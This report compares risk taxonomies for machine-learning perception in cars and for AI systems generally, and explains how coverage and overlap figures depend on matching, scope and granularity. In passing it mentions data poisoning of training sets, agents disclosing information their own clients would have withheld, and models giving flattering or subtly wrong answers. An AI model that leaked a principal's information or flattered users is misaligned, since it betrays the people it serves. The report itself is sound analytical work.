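| Distributional shift over time | Data drift; concept drift | narrow | strict and lenient |
| Leakage in the development cycle | Inappropriate data splitting | close | strict and lenient |
| Insufficient labelling quality | Incorrect data labels | close | strict and lenient |
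| Uncertainty quantification challenges | Uncertainty concerns | close | strict and lenient |
| Brittleness | Lack of robustness | close | strict and lenient |
| Incomprehensibility | Lack of explainability | close | strict and lenient |
| Unknown predictions for rare cases | Unreliability in corner cases | close | strict and lenient |
| Highly limited specifiability of the domain | Inadequate specification of the domain | related | lenient only |
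| Susceptibility to data biases | Discriminative data bias | narrow | lenient only |
| Domain mismatch | Operational data issues | related | lenient only |
| Idiosyncrasies of the model building process | Poor model design choices | related | lenient only |
| Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | Inadequate planning of performance requirements | related | lenient only |
| Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | none | none | no |

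Most of the first eight pairs need little justification. Brittleness and lack of robustness both describe an output that changes too much when the input changes a little. "Leakage" and "inappropriate data splitting" are worded differently, but both refer to test data that end up in development.

Distributional shift over time matches two hazards, data drift and concept drift. In data drift, the inputs change, as when new car models appear on the road. In concept drift, the relation between input and output changes, for example if a town keeps a sign but changes what it requires of drivers. Abrecht and colleagues mostly describe changes in the inputs, so concept drift fits less well, but their general term covers both.

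The pair on rare cases is the weakest match of the eight. Schnitzer and colleagues say that systems behave unreliably in such cases. Abrecht and colleagues put their entry under analysis and evaluation because their concern is that nobody knows how the network will behave. A stricter mapper might have classed this pair as doubtful.

### The doubtful pairs

"Highly limited specifiability" and "inadequate specification" are different concerns. By the first, Abrecht and colleagues mean that nobody could write a complete description of the driving conditions. A document can list the lanes, lights and traffic at an intersection, but not every combination of illumination, colour and texture that a camera might record there. By the second, Schnitzer and colleagues mean that somebody has failed to write an adequate description, which makes it harder to test the system or to detect unfamiliar inputs.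 An engineer can fix an inadequate document by improving it, but even a thorough document doesn't resolve the concern Abrecht and colleagues raise. They recommend recording data in many real situations, so that the dataset includes details nobody thought to specify.

Both lists have an entry on bias. Abrecht and colleagues use the term for any imbalance that the network picks up from its data, such as having fewer wheelchair users than people on foot. They include imbalances that developers create on purpose to help with rare cases, and mention discrimination as one important consequence. Schnitzer and colleagues restrict their entry to discrimination against groups of people and cover other meanings of "bias" under other hazards on their list. A sign detector trained mostly on clean, new signs would be biased only in Abrecht and colleagues' sense.

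Domain mismatch arises when, for instance, the team records its data with a different camera or generates its images by computer. "Operational data issues" covers an unexpected difference between the test data and real operation, which is often how a team would discover the mismatch. Schnitzer and colleagues also list synthetic data as a separate hazard, and Abrecht and colleagues name it as one source of domain mismatch. Another mapper could reasonably count the two hazards together as a full match.

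In their entries on model building, Schnitzer and colleagues worry about a developer making wrong decisions, while Abrecht and colleagues worry about side effects, which can also follow from sensible decisions. The remedy may be the same in practice, since both groups want developers to justify their choices in writing.

The last doubtful pair is about measuring performance. Willers and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 30 km/h that fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. Common metrics count that error as heavily as missing somebody right in front of the car. "Inadequate planning of performance requirements" includes choosing metrics that don't reflect what the system is for, so it could cover this case. It also covers requirements that turn out to be unattainable, which is a different problem.

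No hazard was a plausible match for misalignment. Several concern flaws in what is written down, such as a poor specification or poorly planned requirements, but none covers a network that meets every written requirement and still does something its makers didn't want. For example, two networks may both detect the required share of all stop signs, while one of them misses nearly every sign that is partly behind a branch.

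On the strict reading, the 24 hazards cover 8 of the 14 concerns (57%). On the lenient reading, with the same lists and the same mapper, they cover 13 (93%). Even the strict figure depends on individual matching decisions. It would be 50% without the pair on rare cases, and 64% if domain mismatch counted as a full match.

The strict reading is safer for the engineer's purpose. If she accepts "poor model design choices" as covering everything under model building, she may look only for bad decisions and never check how good decisions affected the network.

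### What only the longer list contains

Fourteen of the 24 hazards appear in the table. Two more, on synthetic data and on over- and underfitting (a network that learns its training examples too closely or not closely enough), come up inside Bosch entries. Abrecht and colleagues mention synthetic data under domain mismatch and over- and underfitting under model building, where they say that the machine-learning literature already documents such general training problems well. That leaves eight hazards with no real counterpart:

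- inappropriate degree of automation
- insufficient development documentation
- inappropriate degree of transparency to end users
- missing requirements for the hardware
- choice of an untrustworthy data source
- lack of data understanding
- harm to users' data privacy
- data poisoning, where an attacker slips malicious examples into the training set

Schnitzer and colleagues class each hazard as technical, socio-technical or procedural. The first six of these eight are procedural, meaning they arise from what people do or fail to do during development. Abrecht and colleagues assume a fixed system with a fixed use, so some of these decisions, such as the degree of automation, are already made. They also keep problems strictly apart from remedies, and criticise another list for mixing the two. On that principle, poor documentation is arguably a missing remedy rather than a concern.

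Hardware is a partial exception. Abrecht and colleagues say that a late prediction can be as bad as a false one, and they want teams to measure the delay on the computer that will run the network. But they say this within their entry on evaluation, so someone comparing only names and headline definitions would miss it.

The Bosch list omits privacy because it is about safety. Street footage shows people's faces, so the carmaker has to deal with privacy elsewhere, but the engineer can leave it out of a worksheet on missed signs.

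Data poisoning is harder to dismiss. The Bosch list's entry on brittleness covers stickers and other inputs designed to fool a running network, but the list has no entry for attacks on the training data, although a poisoned network can cause the same accident. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception*, rated poisoning as a high risk for self-driving cars because they thought it easy to carry out. They acknowledge that they based their ratings on their own judgement, not on incident data. Still, the engineer should add the row. A check on label quality would catch some careless poisoning, but an attacker would presumably try to get past it.

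### Five limitations and nine standards

Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), engineers at Volkswagen and the car-parts maker Valeo, sorted the weaknesses of deep networks into five missing properties, whereas the Bosch and Siemens lists name causes. In *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (HAD stands for highly automated driving), they claim that the five cover such weaknesses comprehensively. Pavlitska and colleagues marked which of nine standards and regulations address each of these five limitations.

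The nine are:

- ISO 26262, on faults in vehicle electronics;
- ISO 21448, on vehicles that are unsafe without any fault;
- ISO/SAE 21434, on vehicle cybersecurity;
- ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles;
- ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles;
- ISO/IEC TR 24028, on trustworthiness in AI;
- ISO/IEC TR 24029, on the robustness of neural networks;
- ISO/IEC TR 5469, the report on AI and functional safety whose definitions of harm and hazard appeared earlier;
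- the EU AI Act.

| Limitation | What the network lacks | Standards with a mark |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | reliable results on data unlike its training data | ISO 21448, PAS 8800, UL 4600, TR 24028, TR 5469, EU AI Act |
| Efficiency | low demands on time, memory and computing power | PAS 8800, UL 4600 |
| Explainability | a traceable route from input to output | UL 4600, TR 24028, TR 5469, EU AI Act |
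| Plausibility | outputs that could be true | ISO 21448, UL 4600 |
| Robustness | resistance to noise, dirt and attacks | all except ISO 26262 |

UL 4600 is the only one with all five marks. ISO 26262 has none, which agrees with Willers and colleagues' 2020 statement that the standard does not cover a network's wrong predictions.

The paper gives no rule for assigning marks, and some are hard to interpret. Pavlitska and colleagues say that ISO 21448 never explicitly mentions deep neural networks, yet they credit it with covering three of the five limitations. The standard does have an annex on machine learning, listed as "Implications for Machine Learning" in Simkin's conference slides, *AI and Functional Safety* (2023). So it may well be relevant to these limitations without discussing networks in depth.

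Pavlitska and colleagues describe PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive guidance of the nine on the risks of machine learning. They say it covers explainability, but their table seems to have no mark for that. In the scope statement of its edition, *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, the British standards body BSI says that the document doesn't focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. An engineer who sees a mark in the table can expect the standard to discuss the subject, but not necessarily to provide a test for it. BSI has also published a worked example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), which takes a machine-learning object detector through the stages of the standard and may help her more directly.

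The table dates both PAS 8800 and TR 24029 to 2022, but the paper's own references give 2024 and 2021, respectively. For PAS 8800, 2024 is surely right, since Abrecht and colleagues still called it an upcoming standard that year. Anyone relying on the table would conclude that the Bosch engineers had overlooked a two-year-old standard. The table's dates for TR 24028, ISO/IEC's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), and the ISO/SAE cybersecurity standard (2021) match the published editions.

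TR 5469 and PAS 8800 also have their own lists, which Pavlitska and colleagues summarise. For camera perception in cars, TR 5469 names six properties: specifiability, generalisation, domain shift, robustness, diversity and confidence. Specifiability, domain shift, robustness and confidence clearly correspond to four of the fourteen Bosch concerns: limited specifiability, domain mismatch, brittleness and uncertainty quantification. Generalisation has no single counterpart, because poor coverage, bias and rare cases can all damage it. "Diversity" might refer to varied data or to several different networks that check one another, so the engineer would need the definition before matching it to anything.

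PAS 8800 lists robustness, generalisation, reliability, predictability, bias and fairness as properties of a model. Robustness and bias are easy to place. Reliability and predictability are so broad that almost any of the fourteen concerns could count as a threat to them, so a match with either would reveal very little. Pavlitska and colleagues rejected this list for their own analysis as too broad for perception. They thought TR 5469's list was too far from the technical behaviour of networks.

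Neither the Bosch nor the Siemens list has an entry for predictions that break the laws of physics, such as a pedestrian of impossible size. Sämann and colleagues include these under plausibility, one of the five limitations, along with overconfident predictions, which the other two lists do cover. Pavlitska and colleagues add the examples of people and cars floating in mid-air, and point out that a false obstacle can trigger a wrong manoeuvre. A sign detector could likewise report a stop sign in the middle of the sky, and the car might brake hard on a motorway.

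That error belongs in the failure column of the worksheet, where lists of causes are little help. Sämann and colleagues give five suitable entries when they explain what they mean by an error: a false detection, a missed detection, an unreliable confidence estimate, an answer that takes too long, and a wrong size or position. The engineer can start with these as failures of her sign detector and then go through the Bosch and Siemens entries as possible causes of each.

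## How much taxonomies overlap, and how coverage is measured

The Siemens hazards include a strict counterpart for 57% of the Bosch concerns. The same matches cover 38% of the Siemens list, or nine of its 24 hazards. Data drift and concept drift count as two of those nine, although both match a single Bosch concern, distributional shift. An overlap percentage is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear which list it is a share of.

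### Three measures

Coverage is the share of one taxonomy's entries that have a counterpart in another, so it has a direction:

coverage of A by B = entries of A with a counterpart in B / all entries of A

Overlap has no direction. It is the entries that two taxonomies share, as a share of all the entries in either:

overlap = shared entries / (shared entries + entries only in A + entries only in B)

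Weighted coverage needs a collection of cases, such as accidents, bug reports or logged errors. Each entry then counts for as much as the number of cases that fall under it:

weighted coverage of A by B = cases under entries of A with a counterpart in B / all cases under A

Suppose the engineer's company logs 200 misread signs in a year. It traces 120 of them to a new camera, which is a domain mismatch, and 10 to misalignment. The other 70 fall under the eight concerns that have a strict counterpart in the Siemens list.

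| Measure | Strict matches | Lenient matches | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the Bosch list by the Siemens list | 8 of 14 (57%) | 13 of 14 (93%) | How much of the Bosch list does a team that uses the Siemens list already have? |
| Coverage of the Siemens list by the Bosch list | 9 of 24 (38%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | How much of the Siemens list does a team that uses the Bosch list already have? |
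| Overlap | 8 of 29 (28%) | 13 of 24 (54%) | How alike are the two lists as wholes? |
| Weighted coverage of the Bosch list by the Siemens list | 70 of 200 (35%) | 190 of 200 (95%) | How many of last year's errors fall under something the Siemens list also names? |

In the overlap figures, the two kinds of drift count as one shared entry. Counting them separately would change the figures slightly, so anyone comparing taxonomies should state how they counted.

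Overlap helps someone decide whether to merge two lists, but it can be low just because one list is longer than the other. If the Siemens list contained all fourteen Bosch concerns, one for one, and ten other hazards, the overlap would still be only 14 of 24. The engineer wants to know what her worksheet lacks, so she needs to measure how much of each published list it covers.

Weighted coverage is closest to what she cares about, but it depends heavily on the cases. One change of camera cut the strict figure from 57% to 35%, and it could rise again with next year's log. The measure gives no weight to failures that nobody has logged, and it counts a misread parking sign as heavily as a missed stop sign unless somebody scores the errors for severity.

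### Seventy-four documents and twenty-four subdomains

The largest count of this kind comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository. To compare its many source documents under a common scheme, Slattery and colleagues started from an existing taxonomy, tried to sort the extracted entries into it, and revised the categories until every relevant entry fit. The resulting scheme has 24 subdomains in seven domains. The source documents address 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, with a range of 1 to 20.

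The figure is much higher in the other direction, where 1,506 of the 1,725 extracted entries (87%) have a place in the scheme. The rest had too little detail or did not meet the team's definition of a risk. A high figure was almost certain because the team had adjusted the scheme to fit the extracted entries.

The average of 8 also doesn't measure what all the documents omit. The 24 subdomains are roughly the documents' pooled contents, so each document's score depends on what the others mention. If none of the 74 documents names a certain risk, the team's scheme has no subdomain for it, and no document scores lower for leaving it out. The average is still good evidence that a company relying on one framework will miss risks that others include.

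In the latest edition, the subdomain on the welfare of AI systems appears in only two frameworks (3%), and the one on risks from several AI systems interacting appears in 7%. More than three quarters of the documents mention something in the broad domain of AI safety failures and limitations. The selection rules account for part of the difference, because Slattery and colleagues left out documents that deal with only one category of risk, one sector or one specific tool. A paper devoted entirely to the welfare of AI systems would not qualify, so the 3% measures how often broad surveys mention the subject, not how much has been written about it. The Bosch list, which deals only with driving, would not qualify either.

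With such small numbers, single coding decisions matter. One more document with an entry on AI welfare would raise that count by half. Slattery and colleagues say that having two people extract and code every entry would have reduced the risk of error. They have not yet tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way.

The figures also change between editions. When the first edition came out, with about 700 risks, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) reported that even the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks in the collection. The broadest document now misses 4 of the 24 subdomains, or 17%. The comparison is rough because the set of documents and the scheme have both changed.

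### Agent failures: 65 types against 14 modes

Coverage can differ much more between the two directions. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) classifies failures of systems in which a language model plans a task, uses software tools, looks at the results and tries again. Its taxonomy has 65 types, based on 397 failure records from research papers and 1,196 "episodes", each describing a single fault, from GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs.

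They compared it with MAST (Cemri and colleagues, 2025), which groups 14 failure modes of multi-agent AI systems into problems of system design, coordination between agents, and checking or ending the work. All 14 modes have at least one counterpart among the 65 types, so the newer taxonomy covers 100% of MAST. However, 63% of the GitHub episodes and 67% of the literature records fall under types with no counterpart in MAST, so MAST's weighted coverage of the newer taxonomy is 37% for GitHub and 33% for the literature. If the modes and types matched one to one, the overlap would be 14 of 65 types, or 22%.

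Li and colleagues say that their mapping concerns what each scheme can express, not which is better, and that MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents. Someone could still quote the 100% alone to argue that MAST is nearly complete, or the 63% alone to promote a new taxonomy.

The types that MAST lacks mostly concern tools, the software environment and outside services. One type, the failure of an external tool or service, accounts for 26% of the GitHub episodes but under 3% of the literature records, where planning mistakes and misread inputs are far more common. Yet the share MAST doesn't cover is nearly the same in both collections, so failures of external tools or services can't fully explain it.

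The comparison is still biased towards the newer taxonomy. Li and colleagues first derived their types from the literature records, then added a type whenever several GitHub episodes showed a mechanism that no existing type covered. Their list fits the GitHub cases because they built it partly from them, an advantage MAST did not have. GitHub is also a selective source, since programmers are more likely to report a crashed tool there than an agent's less obvious error of judgement.

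### Checking the map against cases

A map between types can be wrong about individual cases, so Li and colleagues also had 50 random episodes judged directly on whether MAST could express the failure. By direct judgment, MAST could not express 39 of the 50 failures, and by the map it could not express 33. The two methods agreed on 36 episodes. These published totals determine the four inner cells of the table below (own arithmetic).

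| | Map: type has no MAST counterpart | Map: type has a MAST counterpart | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case judged not expressible in MAST | 29 | 10 | 39 |
| Case judged expressible in MAST | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 33 | 17 | 50 |

The two methods agree on 36 of 50 cases (72%), but methods with their totals, 39 and 33, would agree on 59% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is therefore about 0.32 (own arithmetic), which is only fair agreement. The totals differ by only 6, although the methods disagree on 14 cases.

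The case-by-case judgement agreed with the map in 29 of the 33 cases where the map showed no counterpart, but in only 7 of the 17 where it showed one. On this evidence, a blank in a crosswalk is fairly trustworthy, but a link often fails to cover the case at hand. A type's counterpart may cover only some of its cases. In the driving lists, for example, brittleness matches lack of robustness, but the Bosch entry includes a sign that the network detects in one video frame and loses in the next, which a strict reader of the Siemens definition might not count.

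Fifty cases are too few for a firm conclusion. The two methods disagreed on 14 of them, 10 in one direction and 4 in the other, and if both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur nearly one time in five. Sorting cases into the 65 types is also uncertain, since two people who independently labelled 150 GitHub episodes reached a kappa of only 0.65 on the type. Still, checking 50 cases took little effort compared with building the taxonomy, and few published crosswalks include such a check.

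### Outward maps and inward checks

Galdon Clavell and colleagues measured the coverage of the Eticas taxonomy in two ways. Their outward map has a row for each of the eight public Eticas categories and a column for each of 18 frameworks, including the EU AI Act and IBM's Atlas. Each cell records the best match between any subcategory in the row and the framework: close or exact, weaker, or none. Bias, privacy and security each have a close or exact match in at least ten frameworks, while environmental impact has one in only four frameworks. Because a single subcategory determines the cell's value, a framework can be recorded as a close match for a category even if it omits many of that category's subcategories.

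The map also can't show what Eticas left out, because its rows are Eticas's own categories. If the firm had omitted privacy, the table would have no privacy row and would look just as complete.

Eticas therefore also made an inward check, which starts from someone else's complete list. It chose NIST's twelve areas of generative-AI risk because the list is short and bounded, sorts risks by what can go wrong, as Eticas does, and comes from a body with no ties to the firm. The Eticas taxonomy covers seven areas directly, four partially and one, intellectual property, not at all. Coverage is 58% counting only direct matches and 92% including partial ones.

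An inward check can find a missing topic only if that topic is on the chosen list. NIST's list has no entry for fog or for the welfare of AI systems, so a taxonomy that omits both could still pass. A check against MIT's 24 subdomains would have been harder to pass, and Eticas already maps its entries to them.

In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) filtered 5.7 million Reddit posts down to 575,000 about harm from AI. They had a language model group the complaints into 12 categories and 47 subcategories, without starting from an older taxonomy. Two researchers then looked for each of MIT's 24 subdomains in the new taxonomy and found 13 fully covered, 8 partly covered and 3 missing. The missing subdomains include AI welfare and the concentration of power. Some posts did deal with the missing subjects, but too few for the model to give them a category.

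The Reddit taxonomy also has entries that Rowe and colleagues could not find in MIT's scheme, such as pay algorithms that gig workers consider unfair and grief when a company withdraws an AI companion. Most of these entries could probably fit in MIT's broad subdomains (unfair pay under declining job quality, for instance), so they add detail more than new topics.

Their data also show a weakness of weighting by cases. The model assigned 45% of the posts to user frustration, far more than to any other category. If coverage is weighted by posts, a taxonomy with no entry for annoying software has a serious gap, even though Rowe and colleagues consider most of these complaints a low priority for policymakers.

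### Workplace agents against ten classifications

La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, compared their taxonomy of risks from AI agents at work with ten existing classifications, including AIR 2024 and the MIT Repository. They had a language model write 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong when an agent does, or helps with, one of 2,078 computer-based job tasks, and added 233 real incidents and failure cases. To sort these, they extended an older taxonomy of generative-AI risks to 15 categories. They then recorded whether each category had a full match, a partial match or no match in the existing classifications.

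Nine of the ten classifications have a full match for discriminatory outcomes, and seven have one for physical risks. None has a full match for operational or strategic failures, and most leave them out altogether. Only two have a full match for erroneous actions, where an agent misreads data or gives bad advice.

Weighting categories by their number of scenarios makes the gaps look larger. Erroneous actions, operational failures and strategic failures are 3 of the 15 categories but contain 43% of the generated scenarios (own arithmetic). In the eight classifications without a full match for erroneous actions, at least 43% of the scenarios therefore fall under categories that are at best partly covered. But these weights depend on which possible failures a language model generated. Forty-five workers rated a sample of the scenarios as plausible, which isn't evidence of how often such failures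 happen. The model generated no scenarios for one of the 15 categories, geopolitical and security risks, which exists only because of real incidents. Weighting by generated scenarios would therefore give those incidents no weight.

La Malfa and colleagues also ran a usability test, with different results. Twenty-six workers each classified five risks with the new taxonomy, the generative-AI taxonomy it grew out of, and an earlier edition of MIT's scheme. They could answer "no good fit", but with each taxonomy they found a category for 96% to 98% of the risks. By that measure the older taxonomies have almost no gaps. But in MIT's scheme, 52% of the answers went into one domain, AI system safety, failures and limitations. A category that broad will hold nearly anything, so high coverage by cases can also mean that the categories are vague.

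Records of real incidents would be better weights than generated scenarios or forum posts, though they too include only what somebody noticed and reported. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* describes a tool that shows the risks, reported incidents and governance documents for each subdomain side by side. A reader could weight the coverage figures by the number of incidents in each subdomain.

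### Four explanations for a low figure

Two taxonomies may appear to share few entries because someone matched the entries badly, they cover different subjects, one predates a problem the other lists, or one has a real gap. Checking for bad matches first makes sense because it takes the least work.

Eticas's outward map probably omits at least a related match between its agentic AI category and MIT's scheme. The category's row shows no match of any kind, but the category includes coordination failures and failures that cascade from one agent to another, and MIT's subdomain on multi-agent risks also covers cascading failures. The same row shows a close match with AIR 2024, which isn't among the four frameworks that the accompanying text lists as having direct coverage. A search by hand, a second coder or a test on a sample of cases, like the one Li and colleagues ran, can catch such errors.

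Errors can also make coverage look too high. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), most crosswalks between governance frameworks match individual controls and give too little weight to differences in whether the documents are binding law, whom they govern and what they mean by risk. These differences determine whether a mapping is sound, and an unsound mapping shows no visible sign of the error.

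To decide whether two lists differ only in scope, an engineer needs to read what each was meant to include. Scope can't explain a missing entry in a list that claims to be comprehensive. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists 20 failures of agents that work for different parties and hold private information, such as an agent telling its counterpart something its own client would have kept back. A list for agents that all work for one company has little reason to include that failure. The Eticas taxonomy has no match for intellectual property, also mainly because of scope, since Galdon Clavell and colleagues say that an audit of a system cannot measure copyright and patent questions. A company that trains models on other people's photographs still has to deal with those questions, so if it plans from this taxonomy, its plans will lack the entry whatever the reason for the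 omission.

Scope probably also explains much of what La Malfa and colleagues found about organisations. Several of the ten classifications deal with harm to people and society, so they would not cover a company's lost working hours.

Publication dates are easier to check. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared the dates of their 18 frameworks with the period when AI agents arrived as products. Every binding framework was finished before or during that period, and the four they credit with direct coverage of agents all date from 2025 or later. The best test is whether a later edition of the same list adds the entry. If it does, the engineer can infer little about its authors' current views from the old edition's omission. A crosswalk to an old edition can mislead in the same way. The MIT scheme that La Malfa and colleagues gave their workers had 23 subdomains, and the current one has 24.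 But the date does not explain Eticas's blank for MIT, since Eticas says it used the fourth version of the Repository, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced that December.

Li and colleagues tested how quickly their own list was going out of date. They kept its 65 types fixed and applied them to 69 failure records from 12 studies published between July 2025 and September 2026. All the records fitted except one, "context collapse", which may need a new type. The result is encouraging, but three of the 65 types are general labels for failures with a clear source but an unclear mechanism, and a list with such labels will seldom leave a record unclassified.

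What remains after these checks may be a true gap. The best evidence for one is a real case that falls within the list's scope, happened while the list was current, and fits no entry's definition. The 39 episodes that MAST could not express don't quite meet this standard. MAST is about several agents working together, but Li and colleagues also collected failures of single agents, so we would need to know how many of the 39 came from multi-agent systems.

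*MAADBench* (2026), a test of ways to detect abnormal behaviour in multi-agent systems, is closer to MAST's subject. It had to add two categories to MAST, one for the limits of individual agents and one for errors that spread from earlier steps. Reasoning errors and spreading errors dominated the failures of all five language models tested. The paper describes MAST's original categories as mainly about system-level failures, so an agent's own faulty reasoning may have been outside MAST's scope. The paper's counting rule also inflates the category for spreading errors. It counts each later action that fails because of an earlier failure as a separate case, so one mistake near the start of a long task can add many cases. Counting only the first failure in each chain would give a fairer estimate of how much MAST leaves out.

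## How differences in granularity change the result

Every coverage figure so far uses the entries as published. These entries vary widely in breadth, and splitting or merging them can change a percentage a great deal without adding or removing any failures.

### Splitting and merging

Suppose the engineer's worksheet has ten rows, a published list has ten entries, and six rows match entries exactly. The published list covers 60% of her worksheet. Together the two lists have fourteen distinct entries, so the overlap is 6 of 14, or 43%.

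One of the six matches is "missed sign in bad weather". She decides that different weather needs different remedies, so she splits the row into fog, rain, snow, hail and road spray. The published list's single entry on bad weather is now a broad match for each of her five new rows. The table shows how this and two other edits change the coverage of her worksheet.

| What she does to the worksheet | If any match counts | If only exact matches count |
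|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | 6 of 10 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Splits the matched row on bad weather into five | 10 of 14 (71%) | 5 of 14 (36%) |
| Splits an unmatched row into five instead | 6 of 14 (43%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Groups the ten rows into three broad classes, each containing a match | 3 of 3 (100%) | 0 of 3 (0%) |

The car has the same ten problems throughout, but the overlap also changes. After bad weather is split into five new rows, the overlap is 10 of 18 (56%) if all five count as shared and 5 of 19 (26%) if none do.

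If *m* of *n* entries have a match, splitting one matched entry into *k* pieces changes coverage to (*m* + *k* − 1) / (*n* + *k* − 1) when any match counts, and to (*m* − 1) / (*n* + *k* − 1) when only exact matches count. For example, if six of ten entries have a match, splitting a matched entry for bad weather into fifty kinds changes coverage from 60% to 93% under the first rule and to 8% under the second.

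Coverage also depends on how she groups the rows. If she puts the four unmatched rows in one separate class, coverage is 2 of 3 classes (67%). If she spreads them over two classes, it is 1 of 3 (33%).

This can happen without dishonesty, because people probably make the finest distinctions in the subjects they know best, and other lists often cover those subjects too. The Bosch engineers, for instance, split one concern into four, all of which their earlier description already included.

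In the other direction, the engineer's worksheet covers 6 of the 10 published entries no matter how finely she divides bad weather, provided narrow matches count. That figure does depend on how the publisher divided its list.

### 314 types against twelve areas

The AIR 2024 taxonomy and NIST's list for generative AI are an extreme case. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) describes how a team from several universities and companies read eight government policies from the EU, the US and China and sixteen policies from nine AI companies. They read line by line without using language models, which might invent risks. They recorded 314 specific types of risk and grouped them into 45 categories, then 16, then 4.

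NIST has twelve areas and AIR 2024 has 314 types, so even if every NIST area had an exact counterpart, exact matches would cover only about 4% of AIR 2024. If broad matches count, a single NIST area can cover dozens of types.

The 314 types are also uneven. The team produced 60 of them by combining each kind of discriminatory activity with each of twenty protected characteristics, such as age or religion. Another 72 combine ways of violating privacy with types of sensitive data. Together these make up 132 types. A list that dealt only with privacy and discrimination, and dealt with them thoroughly, would therefore cover:

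- 2 of NIST's 12 areas (17%);
- 2 of the 16 broad categories in AIR 2024 (13%);
- 4 of its 45 categories (9%);
- 132 of its 314 types (42%).

The combinations are useful for testing, since a model may protect health records and still leak locations. The team acknowledges that companies don't usually try to prevent each of the 72 privacy violations separately. Measuring coverage as a share of all 314 entries is therefore a problem, because it counts each combination as a separate risk.

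A finer list isn't necessarily broader. Environmental impact is one of NIST's twelve areas, but Galdon Clavell and colleagues found no counterpart for their environmental category in the finer AIR 2024.

### The same policies at four levels

AIR 2024 has four levels, so it can show how the result for one set of documents changes as the categories get finer. The table uses the American executive order on AI of October 2023. The percentages were calculated for this report.

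| Level | Number of categories | Example | Categories in the executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | System and operational risks | 4 (100%) |
| 2 | 16 | Operational misuses | 8 (50%) |
| 3 | 45 | Advice in heavily regulated industries | 16 (36%) |
| 4 | 314 | Medical or pharmaceutical advice | the order seldom goes into this much detail |

The paper also gives 20 as the number of level-3 categories in the order, which would make coverage at that level 44%. With either count, coverage falls at each finer level.

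The team made its main comparisons between companies and governments at level 3, because the European and American documents mostly stop there. A company policy got a full mark for a category if it mentioned any level-4 risk in that category, and half a mark if it only referred to the subject in passing. Eticas's framework map uses a similar rule, marking each category by its best-matching subcategory.

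At level 3, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Baidu covered more than 90% of the twenty categories in China's rules for generative AI services. The paper names advice in heavily regulated industries and the unsafe operation of autonomous systems as exceptions. Both fall under operational misuses at level 2, so a comparison at that level could easily have hidden them.

Policies that all cover a category at level 3 can each miss much of it at level 4. All thirteen sets of company policies mention harassment, so its coverage at level 3 is complete. Level 4 divides harassment into eleven types, including bullying, threats, trolling and doxxing (publishing somebody's private details), and no company's policy mentions more than six. The two most detailed policies, from Cohere and DeepSeek, mention six each, but two sets of six drawn from eleven could have as few as one type in common.

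Some policies share the level-3 heading "celebrating suffering" but forbid different things under it. Cohere forbids belittling victims, Mistral forbids denying well-documented atrocities such as the Holocaust, and DeepSeek and Baidu forbid glorifying wars of aggression. The team concludes that agreement at level 2 can be superficial and may not reflect any consistency at level 4.

Its comparison of governments appears to show the opposite. The stated number of level-3 categories common to the EU, the US and China is seven, but the list contains ten, so the shared part is 16% or 22% of the 45. The paper also reports significant overlap at level 4 within these categories, on the grounds that all three governments mention biased algorithms, missing human oversight and mistaken decisions under automated decision-making, and that the risks they mention under privacy are similar.

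This finding is weaker than the one about harassment. The paper gives examples but no count, and also describes the European and American rules as mostly too general for level 4. Unlike missing oversight, the level-4 entries under automated decision-making in the team's later benchmark are kinds of decision, such as who qualifies for a loan or a place in education.

All these results describe policies as of mid-2024. The EU's AI Act had not yet taken effect then, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Companies revise their policies often, and the team counted OpenAI's old and new policies as separate sets.

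*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used the same 45 categories to compare safety benchmarks, which are sets of test questions for language models. HEx-PHI covered 23 categories (51%), HarmBench 12 (27%) and SALAD-Bench 32 (71%). HEx-PHI has only eleven categories of its own, so if each could match only one of the 45, its coverage would be at most 11 of 45, or 24%.

### Remedies and what they cost

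The obvious fix is to compare two lists at the finest level they share. The engineer would count her five weather rows as one, and coverage would return to 60%. For AIR 2024 and NIST, the shared level is roughly NIST's twelve areas, so the comparison would lose most of the detail in AIR 2024. A policy that forbids leaking locations but ignores health records would count as covering data privacy. Splitting NIST's areas instead would require inventing entries for NIST.

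Zeng and colleagues chose level 3 as a compromise, reasoning that much broader or finer categories might make the mapping less accurate. *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a little evidence that finer categories reduce accuracy. It describes sorting a language model's answers into three, five or seven categories. Accuracy was 96.8% with three and 89.1% with seven, where the human annotators disagreed more. But with three categories, helpful answers that were subtly wrong or flattering were grouped with good ones. This is a single preprint about sorting answers, so it only suggests what might happen with crosswalks.

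Finding the shared level can be hard because two lists of similar length may still differ in how finely they divide particular subjects. *An openly available OpenStreetMap-to-Foursquare category benchmark for points of interest* (2025) gives an example from digital maps. After cleaning, OpenStreetMap had 1,205 labels for kinds of place and Foursquare had 1,244 categories, but many of the OpenStreetMap labels had no counterpart at the same level. The mappers had to assign each of these to one of Foursquare's broad main categories. Adding a third list may require a coarser shared level and so change the figure for the original pair.

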